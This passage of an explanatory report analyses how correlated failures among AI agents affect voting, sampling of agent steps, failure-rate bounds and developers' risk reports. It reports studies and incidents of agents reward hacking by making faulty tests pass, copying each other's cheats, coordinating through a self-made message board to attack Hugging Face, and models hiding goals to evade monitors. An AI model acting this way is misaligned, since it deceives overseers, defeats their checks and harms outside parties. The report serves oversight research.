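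*p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a single call per move would produce about a thousand errors over the puzzle. Voting reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution. The required lead grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

These figures depend on errors being independent, which Meyerson and colleagues checked before the full run. They tested the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

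To reduce these shared errors, the system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong. Errors were therefore correlated even in this simple puzzle, though not strongly enough to make the voting fail.

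The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Every move was small and about equally difficult, and the current position contained all the information needed to choose the next one. An agent fixing a software fault often has to work out the steps itself, and two good repairs may look different, which makes votes harder to count.

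Most importantly, voting requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one at every step. If the model chose the right move only 40% of the time and a particular wrong move more often, the vote would pick the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would make this worse. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one step with an unusually high error rate could make a long task fail. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the system also had to divide up the task, but leave more general uses to future work.

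Other developers have assumed independence on much less uniform tasks. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that voting among five agents reduces a 5% error rate to 0.11%. They justify the assumption by citing different random seeds and sampling settings, though they also consider correlated errors. Random seeds can make a model's answers vary, but they don't make a hard question easier. If 2% of the questions led most of the agents to the same wrong answer, the vote would be wrong on at least about 2% of all questions.

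### When agents copy one another

Unlike the agents and reviewers discussed so far, which worked separately, agents that share their work can also pass on bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests it could see was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the test's wrong answer for that one input.

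When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of copying, because cheats would appear in the record more often on problems that invite cheating. When Vaid planted the record, adding one accepted cheat raised the share of agents who cheated from 44% to 96%.

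The 44% had no cheat to copy. Their instructions said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, and Vaid found that this sentence was enough to make many agents cheat even when they worked alone. The shared instruction was therefore a common cause that led many agents to cheat separately, and the record then spread cheating to most of the others.

Catching the cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, even though nearly all of these cheats were labelled "rejected". A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better when the record had no labels, with 20% of agents cheating after a warning. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

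Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Without warnings, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

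The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that agents can copy cheating, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

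An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can also coordinate when their developer intends to keep them apart. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through a message board they had set up in a shared software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

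These 700 agents had several things in common before they exchanged any messages. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and all could reach the same repository. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says the main model involved was an unreleased OpenAI model and attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents then influenced each other directly through the message board. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, a single coordinating agent had given the agent assignments, either directly or through other agents.

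The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, were missing some of the communication, and relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the agents' decisions to join the attack were clearly not independent.

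## How should overseers sample an agent's work?

An agent can produce far more work than anyone can read, so an overseer has to sample it. The best sample depends on whether the overseer wants to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes or to catch the harmful ones. If errors were independent, a random 10% of steps would do about as well as any other 10% for both purposes. When errors cluster, each extra step from the same stretch of work adds less to an estimate, but a spot check is more likely to hit part of a cluster than it would be to hit a single isolated error.

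### How much is another step worth?

Suppose a reviewer reads a long stretch of consecutive steps and counts the wrong ones. If errors follow a two-state chain, the variance of that count is larger than it would be with independent errors by a factor of

(1 + *λ*)/(1 − *λ*),

where *λ* is the error rate after a wrong step minus the error rate after a correct one. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated, *λ* was 0.37 for software tasks and 0.53 for terminal tasks, which gives factors of 2.2 and 3.2. A thousand consecutive steps therefore tell the reviewer about as much as 456 independent steps in software and 309 in terminal work.

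The real loss is probably larger, because errors in these runs stayed more likely for longer after a mistake than they do in the chain. Spacing out the sampled steps helps, since steps five apart are almost independent in the chain (the correlations are 0.01 and 0.04), but it can't remove differences between runs. If the only goal is an accurate estimate, it's best to sample one step from each of many runs. But the reviewer then has to learn the background of every run, so checking a few steps from each may be a better use of time.

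### More tasks or more repeats?

The same reasoning applies to whole runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, consider an evaluator who runs an agent *T* times on each of *n* tasks. The variance of the average success rate is

(variance between tasks)/*n* + (variance within tasks)/(*nT*).

A fixed budget of runs fixes *nT* and therefore the second term, so the evaluator can only reduce the first term, by using more tasks and running each one fewer times. In the paper's example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

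Repeat runs of the same task may also become less useful as models improve, because overseers learn less from a second run when an agent is more consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues measured the correlation between runs on the three difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and from 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5, and was higher for GPT-5 at every level.

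Treating repeated runs of a task as new tasks makes an estimate look much more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded 48% of the time. If all 400 runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points. Because there were only 20 tasks, it was 7.3 points, and more repeats could hardly reduce it.

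Repeats are more useful if the overseer cares only about a fixed list of tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted the same 128 tasks four times each. It solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. Across both sessions, it failed 83 tasks all eight times and solved 10 all eight times. The formula for independent runs gives each session's success rate a standard error of 1.75 points. If the overseer wants to know how the agent would score on the same tasks again, the right figure is about 1.0, because most tasks turn out the same way each time. If the overseer wants to know how it would do on new tasks of the same kind, the published variances imply a standard error of about 3.0 points.

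Repeated runs are worthwhile when an evaluator is comparing two versions of an agent on one benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

Different tasks may not be independent either, for example if they come from the same code repository. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems 18.8% of the time. Treating each repository as a unit reduced this to 3.5%.

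### What does a clean record show?

Overseers of an agent that looks safe often have no failures to count. If *n* independent runs are all clean, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate that would give a 5% chance of *n* clean runs in a row, which is roughly 3/*n*. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that 29 clean runs are needed to put the rate below 10% with 95% confidence, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%.

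A thousand independent clean runs therefore bound the failure rate at about 0.3%. If the runs are instead 20 repeats of each of 50 tasks, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.58, as in the Toolathlon data, the effective sample size falls to 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.58), or about 83. The bound then rises to about 3.6%.

This is only a rough guide, because the effective sample size describes how much an average varies, not how likely a completely clean record is. The actual bound on the failure rate depends on how risk varies between tasks. Suppose the agent fails 58% of the time on a few risky tasks and never on the others. Twenty clean repeats would make it almost certain that a task isn't risky. But after 50 clean tasks, up to about 6% of all tasks could still be risky, for an overall failure rate of up to about 3.4%. If risk varies smoothly between tasks, following a beta distribution,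 the bound is about 2%. Both bounds are several times the 0.3% that independence implies.

The figure of 0.58 also comes from ordinary failures, and rare harms may have a different correlation. If a harm is a random slip, equally likely in any task, the correlation is near zero and the bound is close to 0.3%. If the harm always happens in one kind of situation and never elsewhere, the correlation is near one. The thousand runs then give only as much information as 50 independent runs, and the bound is about 6%. Overseers can't tell from a record with no failures which of these is true. If they instead run 1,000 different tasks once each, and the tasks are a random sample of the agent's work, the bound is 0.3% whatever the correlation between repeats.

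An estimated failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as one observation. In the test by Tunctürk and colleagues, GPT-5-mini completed 90 runs on nine chemicals without a failure. Treating all the runs as independent, the researchers estimated the model's failure rate at between 0.05% and 3.6%, depending on their starting assumptions. When they counted each chemical as one observation, the range became 0.4% to 34%.

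A run without failures is also evidence of a low failure rate only if the failure could have happened in it. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cutting off a grading program's internet access would make it reject code it had previously accepted. The grader rejected none of 281 solutions, which would suggest an upper bound of about 1.1% on the rejection rate. But for 222 of them, the change didn't affect the grader's setup, so they could not have revealed a problem. The other 59 give an upper bound of 4.95% on the share of solutions rejected, if they are independent. They came from only 25 tasks, and the upper bound on the share of tasks with any rejection is 11.29%. Neither of these two bounds rules out the 3% rate that the researchers had set out to test for.

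Reliability engineers have studied how to assess software when nobody knows how dependent the tests are on one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence, and apply them to a safety system for a nuclear power plant. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that these doubts hardly matter in some cases but are too important to ignore in others. It also finds that a test record with no failures can give less confidence than one with some. One possible reason is that a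 record with no failures suggests the tests were all alike, while a few failures show that they covered a range of conditions.

Even when trials are independent, a clean record provides little evidence about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much 520 harmless responses should shift someone's belief between two possible harm rates. They multiply the odds of the lower rate by about 14 if the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if it is between 0.1% and 0.05%. These figures assume independent responses. If the responses instead came from running 26 prompts 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.58 between responses to the same prompt, the factor of 14 would fall to about 1.2.

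Kaur suggests better-aimed tests instead of bigger ones. If a test brings out harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one clean result provides as much evidence as clean results on about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the lower pair of rates. These percentages are illustrative, and someone would have to measure them for a real test.

### Can people check the checker?

Overseers can have an AI judge read every run and have people check some of its verdicts. But the judge's accuracy on a calibration set may not carry over to other runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with a single accuracy figure produced errors of up to 19 percentage points.

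The recommended method is to have people check a random sample of the runs being evaluated. Suppose a judge passes 700 of 1,000 runs, and people recheck 100 runs picked at random. If the judge wrongly passed eight of those and wrongly failed two, it overcounted successes by six per 100 runs, so the corrected estimate is about 640 successes. This works however the judge's mistakes cluster, because the random sample is representative of all the runs. In simulations, checking 12% of runs kept the average error at about two percentage points. Estimating the judge's accuracy separately for 48 kinds of run gave an average error of 19 points with 600 human-checked examples and 8 points with 4,800.

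Targeting the checks improves an estimate's precision surprisingly little. Ameur and colleagues also tried a pilot round of random checks followed by a second round that concentrated on runs whose outcomes were hardest to predict. In their simulation, random checking alone gave an estimate with a variance only about 8% above that of the best possible plan, so the second round could improve it only slightly.

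Targeted checks are much more useful for catching harm. An overseer who uses them can still estimate how many errors the agent makes, as long as every run has a known chance above zero of being selected. For example, a reviewer might read every run that deletes files and a random 5% of the rest, then count each error found in that 5% sample 20 times. If the reviewer never reads any of the other runs, the data can't show how many errors they contain.

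Overseers who check results as they come in also have to avoid stopping as soon as those results look decisive. Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 54% of their simulations. They offer wider intervals that remain valid however often someone checks, but these assume independently drawn tasks, so they don't solve the clustering problem.

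### Scattered steps or whole runs?

Clustering can help when the aim is to catch errors. A reviewer who reads a random 10% of steps has a 10% chance of reading any given error. But at the transition rates Rahman and colleagues report, a streak of consecutive errors lasts 1.7 steps on average in software tasks and 2.4 in terminal tasks. The reviewer therefore has about a 16% chance of reading at least one step of a given streak in software tasks, and about 21% in terminal tasks.

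The advantage is larger for whole runs, because a flawed run may contain several spells. The table compares two ways to read 10% of all steps: reading one run in ten from start to finish, or reading steps picked at random from every run. It assumes that a reviewer always recognises an error when reading the whole run.

| Wrong steps in the run | Whole runs | Scattered steps, all errors recognisable alone | Scattered steps, 30% recognisable alone |
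|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 6 | 10% | 47% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |

Reading whole runs and reading steps scattered across runs turn up the same number of wrong steps on average. Reading whole runs finds all ten errors in one bad run out of ten, while reading scattered steps finds at least one error in about two bad runs out of three. An overseer who only needs to know which runs deserve a closer look should prefer to read scattered steps.

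Scattering the sampled steps depends on a reviewer recognising an error from one step, and many errors don't look wrong in isolation. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory took a long series of sensible steps after its mistake. Even with the whole run to read, the best AI judges located the first mistake in fewer than a third of flawed software and terminal runs. For a run with ten wrong steps, scattering is still better if a reviewer can recognise more than about 11% of them in isolation. For a run with a single wrong step, it is worse whenever context helps at all. The flawed software and terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' study contained about six wrong steps on average, for which the break-even point is about 17%.

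Those break-even points assume that a reviewer's chance of recognising one error doesn't depend on whether they recognised the others. If all ten errors follow from the same false belief, a reviewer who can't see the problem in one step probably can't see it in the others, so scattering loses part of its advantage.

Overseers can compromise by sampling short, scattered blocks of steps and giving the reviewer the original request and the current state of the files with each block. With blocks of five steps, the reviewer has about a 25% chance of seeing at least one of ten consecutive errors, which is well below 65% but better than 10%. If the ten errors are far enough apart to fall in ten different blocks, the chance is 65% again.

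AI judges could read every run in full and pass the suspicious ones to people, but current judges are poor filters. Results from Rahman and colleagues imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of flawed software runs and about 55% of sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of sound runs but missed 68% of flawed ones. If one run in twenty were flawed, an overseer who read only what GPT-5.5 flagged would read more than half of all runs and miss nearly a fifth of the flawed ones.

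### Where should the checks go?

If early mistakes cause later ones, checking early is worthwhile. Given where Rahman and colleagues found first mistakes, a check at step 10 would come after the first mistake in most flawed terminal runs, with more than half of a typical run left. It would come too soon to catch the first mistake in most flawed software runs. An early check also has to examine what the agent believes and plans, such as which directory it thinks it is in, because visible signs of failure usually come later.

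If the agent repairs most of its own errors, early checks waste effort on problems it would have fixed anyway. Agents usually solved software tasks despite making a mistake, so for these tasks it makes more sense to check the result at the end of each stage, after the agent has run its tests.

Overseers should make an exception for irreversible actions and require approval before the agent takes them, instead of sampling them afterwards. Reading a random 10% of steps would have caught only six or seven of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, and only after the damage was done. Recognising such actions in time is difficult. A simple keyword scan missed 77% of the 65, so a rule based on what an action can change, such as whether it can delete the only copy of something, is likely to work better than a list of dangerous commands.

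Teams of agents need checks where an error would spread furthest. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible checkpoints by multiplying how long an agent has gone unchecked by the number of later outputs that depend on its work. An output that passes becomes a trusted starting point, so if a later check fails, the agents redo only the work that came after that output. The method used 17% to 41% fewer tokens than two heavier checking schemes but scored slightly lower on a set of coordination tasks.

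Sometimes the agent's logs contain too few examples of the situations an overseer cares about. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes using a limited number of extra test runs on situations that will be common in use but are rare in the existing logs. The method made estimates of performance much more accurate in simple simulated worlds and a driving task, but it has not yet shown the same benefit for agents built on language models.

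Once a check finds an error, the reviewer should read the steps on both sides of it. In a two-state chain, the step before an error and the step after it each have a 40% chance of being wrong in software tasks and a 58% chance in terminal tasks. An error found by random sampling belongs to a spell of 2.4 wrong steps on average in software tasks and 3.8 in terminal tasks. These spells are longer than the average spell because a random check is more likely to land in a long one. Reading backwards matters most, since the error may result from an earlier misjudgment. If the errors come from a hard task rather than from one error causing the next, the reviewer should also look at other runs of the same task.

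The extra steps help catch errors, but counting them as part of the random sample inflates the estimated error rate. Suppose a reviewer samples steps at random, reads the next step after every error, and counts everything together. The estimate would be about 6.4% in software, where the true rate in the chain is 4.8%, and 16% in terminal work, where the true rate is 11.2%. The reviewer can avoid this by keeping separate tallies for the random sample and the follow-up steps.

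None of these plans helps if whatever misled the agent also misleads the reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it. The agent's own account is the weakest, followed by logs that its provider controls. Stronger records let an outsider detect later tampering, and the strongest are also hard to fabricate in the first place. But a record that nobody has altered may still be incomplete. In one register they discuss, the monitoring organisation excluded 82 of 3,413 web addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page.

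Even a complete and authentic record can contain the same error the agent made. If an agent took a price from an outdated web page, a reviewer who checks it against a perfect log of that page will approve the wrong price. To catch the error, the reviewer has to look the price up elsewhere, such as in the supplier's current catalogue.

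## What does dependence do to estimates of risk?

An overseer can use sampling to estimate how often agents fail on average, but groups of agents with the same average can pose very different dangers. Suppose a company runs a thousand agents, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure each day. The company should expect an average of one serious failure a day, whether or not the agents' failures are related. The table shows what changes if some or all of the failures come from a cause that makes every agent fail on the same day.

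| Source of failures | Average per day | Days with no failures | Days with ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 37% | One in 9 million |
| A tenth from a shared cause | 1 | 41% | One in 10,000 |
| All from a shared cause | 1 | 99.9% | One in 1,000 |

If a thousand agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and their failures are independent, ten or more should fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If the failures all share a cause, 99.9% of days pass without a failure, but all thousand agents fail together about once every three years.

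The company needs only the average number of failures if the harms add up, like the cost of refunds. It also needs to know how often failures happen together if it can deal with only a few incidents a day, or if failures make each other worse. For example, if damage grew with the square of the number of failures in a day, the average damage would be 500 times higher with a shared cause than with independent failures.

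The case in the middle row is the hardest to recognise. On an ordinary day, its logs look almost the same as those of independent agents. The shared cause occurs about once in 27 years, so a company that ran the agents for five years would have only a one-in-six chance of seeing it.

### What does a clean record rule out?

A record with no failures quickly rules out frequent independent failures, but it is weak evidence against failures with a shared cause. If the thousand agents fail independently, they have a 5% chance of going three days without a failure. If all their failures share a cause, they have a 61% chance of going even 500 days without one.

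Suppose an overseer initially thinks the agents are equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have the shared cause. After 500 days without a failure, the overseer should still give the shared cause a 38% chance. Lowering that to 5% would take about eight failure-free years.

Running more agents doesn't help if they always fail together. A thousand such agents running for 500 days give the company only 500 independent observations, not 500,000. If none fails in that time, the usual upper bound on each agent's daily failure rate is 0.6%, not 0.0006%.

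Even this assumes that the shared cause could have appeared on any of those days, but it might appear only in a kind of task that the agents haven't yet received. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because of "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". Repeating the old evaluations would probably not have revealed these failures. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories.

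### Which way does the error go?

Assuming independence can make a risk estimate too low or too high, depending partly on whether harm requires one failure or several. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and any error makes the task fail. However the errors are related, the chance of failure is at most 10%, the sum of the ten risks. Assuming independence gives 9.6%, which is close to that worst case.

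Independent failures are close to the best case when harm requires three safeguards to fail at once. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance of harm is one in a million when the failures are independent, but one in a hundred when the safeguards always fail together.

| Estimate | Error from assuming independence | When this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error-free long run | Too low | The average error rate is right, but errors cluster in some runs |
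| Success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon | Too low | The hazard falls with task length |
| Success on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon | Too high | The hazard falls with task length |
| Chance that at least one retry succeeds | Too high | Runs tend to fail on the same tasks |
| Chance that every safeguard fails | Too low | The safeguards share weaknesses |
| Chance that many agents fail at once | Too low | The agents share a cause of failure |

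The error on short tasks may seem to conflict with the ten-step example because the two start from different information. The example takes each step's error rate as known, while an analyst using time horizons infers the risk on short tasks from an agent's success on longer ones. If the hazard falls with length, assuming a constant rate underestimates the risk on short tasks. Ord points out that a faster-falling hazard is therefore neither better nor worse in itself when the 50% horizon stays the same.

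Underestimating success on long tasks is cautious if someone wants to rely on the agent, but not if the task is harmful. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 10% of the time on 33-hour tasks if its hazard were constant, and on 74-hour tasks if its hazard fell over time (*κ* = 0.6). Someone who assumed a constant hazard when it was actually falling would therefore underestimate the length of cyberattack the agent could complete one time in ten.

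Dependence does not always shift estimates in these directions, because the later parts of a chain can be harder in context, and safeguards designed to have different weaknesses can fail together less often than independent ones.

### Does a model fail the same way every time?

Dependence is most dangerous when a model does the same wrong thing whenever some condition holds, and every copy of the model has the same flaw. Suppose an agent makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of tasks and also leaks passwords whenever a request mentions a particular company. The 5% figure doesn't measure the risk of a leak, and halving it wouldn't reduce that risk. If one request in 10,000 mentions the company, a test of 1,000 random requests has a 90% chance of missing the problem. But if the company is in the news, thousands of copies may leak passwords on the same day.

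Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, present evidence that failures on long tasks are mostly of a different kind. They ran AI models at least 30 times on each question or task and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are inconsistent.

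For a test that a model either passes or fails, error incoherence is the chance that a retry will pass. If the model fails 20% of the time, the error is 0.20, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so error incoherence is 80%. Across many tests, error incoherence is the chance that a new attempt will pass a test that the last attempt failed. In the Toolathlon data described earlier, that chance was only about 10%, so by this measure the failures were mostly consistent.

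Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so they also split the runs on each question or task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs were more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

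Hägele and colleagues also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change, so voting can correct inconsistent mistakes but not consistent ones. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, copies of a model would be less likely to all cause the same harm at once.

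Critics soon disputed how far these results support that conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected to the claim that larger models are often more incoherent, because incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of three settings. But one was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models, and the other used small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the overall relationship between incoherence and model size is complex, and called the effect of task length "extremely robust".

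Even that effect may come from the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long reasoning can make more answers look plausible than short reasoning can. Comparing long and short runs on the same question would not rule this out. The cause matters less to someone who only wants to predict whether a retry will help.

RobertM also objected that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias towards a wrong goal. The Toolathlon failures illustrate this, because an agent can fail an impossible task every time without being malicious. High bias is therefore not in itself a sign of misalignment.

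A low share of bias isn't necessarily reassuring either. Suppose a model randomly fails 10% of its attempts at every task, so its error incoherence is 90%. If it also develops a flaw that makes it fail every attempt at one task in a thousand, its error incoherence drops only to 89%, but that flaw could affect every copy of the model at once.

RobertM also argued that the paper's assumptions exclude models that deliberately hide a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently produce the wrong outcome. This is true by definition, but an experiment would detect the bias only if it included the conditions under which the model acts on the hidden goal. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs clear right answers, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

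Replying to RobertM, a member of the paper's research team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. They did not measure whether errors within a single run are correlated. An agent could go wrong in a different way in each run and still make a long series of related errors every time.

Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives behind their tasks were sound. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias will come to dominate models' errors as the models get better at pursuing that objective. The July 2026 incident, in which hundreds of agents joined an attack to find out how a test was scored, fits this concern better than it fits random failure.

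### How do developers' risk reports treat dependence?

AI developers now publish reports that combine evidence about many safeguards into an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 does this partly by multiplication. According to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment: problems it has already seen, unknown problems that affect a wide range of inputs (pervasive), and unknown problems that appear only in specific situations (context-dependent). For each kind, the risk is roughly the chance that the problem exists, times the harm it would do, times the chance that nobody prevents it. The post summarises most of these factors in words such as "low" and "very low".

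Multiplying probabilities doesn't require assuming independence if each probability is conditional on the earlier events, by the chain rule. Anthropic does this to some extent. It considers successful mitigation likely for known and context-dependent problems but only somewhat likely for unknown pervasive ones.

However, much of the argument depends on one claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. This claim supports both treating the absence of warning signs as evidence that severe misalignment is rare and expecting Anthropic to catch a misaligned model in time. If the claim is wrong, both conclusions become unreliable.

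An example with made-up numbers shows how much dependence could matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, it has a 25% chance of being severely misaligned, and Anthropic would fail to stop the harm 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.5% and 3%. Averaged over both cases, the chance of misalignment is about 1% and the chance of failing to stop the harm is about 5%. Multiplying these averages as if they were independent gives a risk of 0.05%. The actual risk is about 0.46%, nearly ten times higher, and almost all of it comes from the case where the model has strong covert capabilities.

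Anthropic's argument also includes a chain of conditional claims: a harmful model would probably make many attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. Many attempts are more reassuring if they are varied. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each of 50 attempts, it will catch at least one 99.5% of the time. But suppose the monitor always recognises a tenth of the possible methods and never recognises the others. If the model picks one method at random and uses it every time, the chance of detection is 10%, however many attempts it makes.

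Anthropic also argues that current models aren't capable enough to get right everything a catastrophic plan would require. This is the same calculation from the attacker's side. A model that succeeds half the time at each of a plan's six stages has a 1.6% chance of completing the plan if its successes are independent, but the chance could be as high as 50% if the same skill determines success at every stage.

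A single gap can also disable a safeguard across a large amount of traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The filters could not have blocked any dangerous request there, no matter how rarely they miss one elsewhere.

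Tests of one component may not show how well the whole system works. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed "one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system". Such a test can measure how often that component fails, but not how often the rest of the system fails at the same time.

OpenAI is also moving towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out "defense in depth", with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and further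 protections after release.

Some of these layers are more likely than others to fail together. An alignment test and a monitor could both fail if the model recognises that it is being watched and hides its intentions, whereas a sandbox can restrict what the model does whatever its goals are. A safety case that relies on several layers therefore needs evidence about whether the same model behaviour could defeat more than one of them.

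Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grading an audit by its weakest aspect, so that strength in one area can't make up for dependence in another. In their model, a company's own audit team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs together reveal only 5.9% of the faults they could in principle detect. This figure depends on two assumed values, one of which is the share of the second agent's misses that the agent it audits also makes, set at 90%.

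### When is independence good enough?

The independence assumption keeps the calculation simple, so anyone can check it and see what it leaves out. That is harder with a model that has several uncertain parameters.

Assuming a constant hazard also works reasonably well for rough comparisons near the middle of the success curve. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, a constant hazard predicts 71% success on five-hour tasks and 25% on twenty-hour tasks. The Weibull curve with *κ* = 0.6 predicts 63% and 35%. These differences are small compared with the 17-fold difference between the two curves' 99% horizons. If two agents' curves have the same shape, the agent with the longer 50% horizon is more likely to succeed at every task length, so assuming a constant hazard doesn't change their ranking.

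More realistic models often need data that nobody has, such as records of safeguards failing together. A correlation based on guesswork may look precise but be no better than an openly stated assumption of independence.

Analysts can check how much a risk estimate depends on the assumed correlation between failures. Tunctürk and colleagues modelled a vote among three AI models and varied the share of the best model's failures that came from a common cause. Raising that share from zero to 100% increased their upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best model rarely failed. Raising the failure rate of the vote-counting software from 0.1% to 5% increased the upper estimate to 10.8%. In this case, improving that software would matter more than measuring the correlation.

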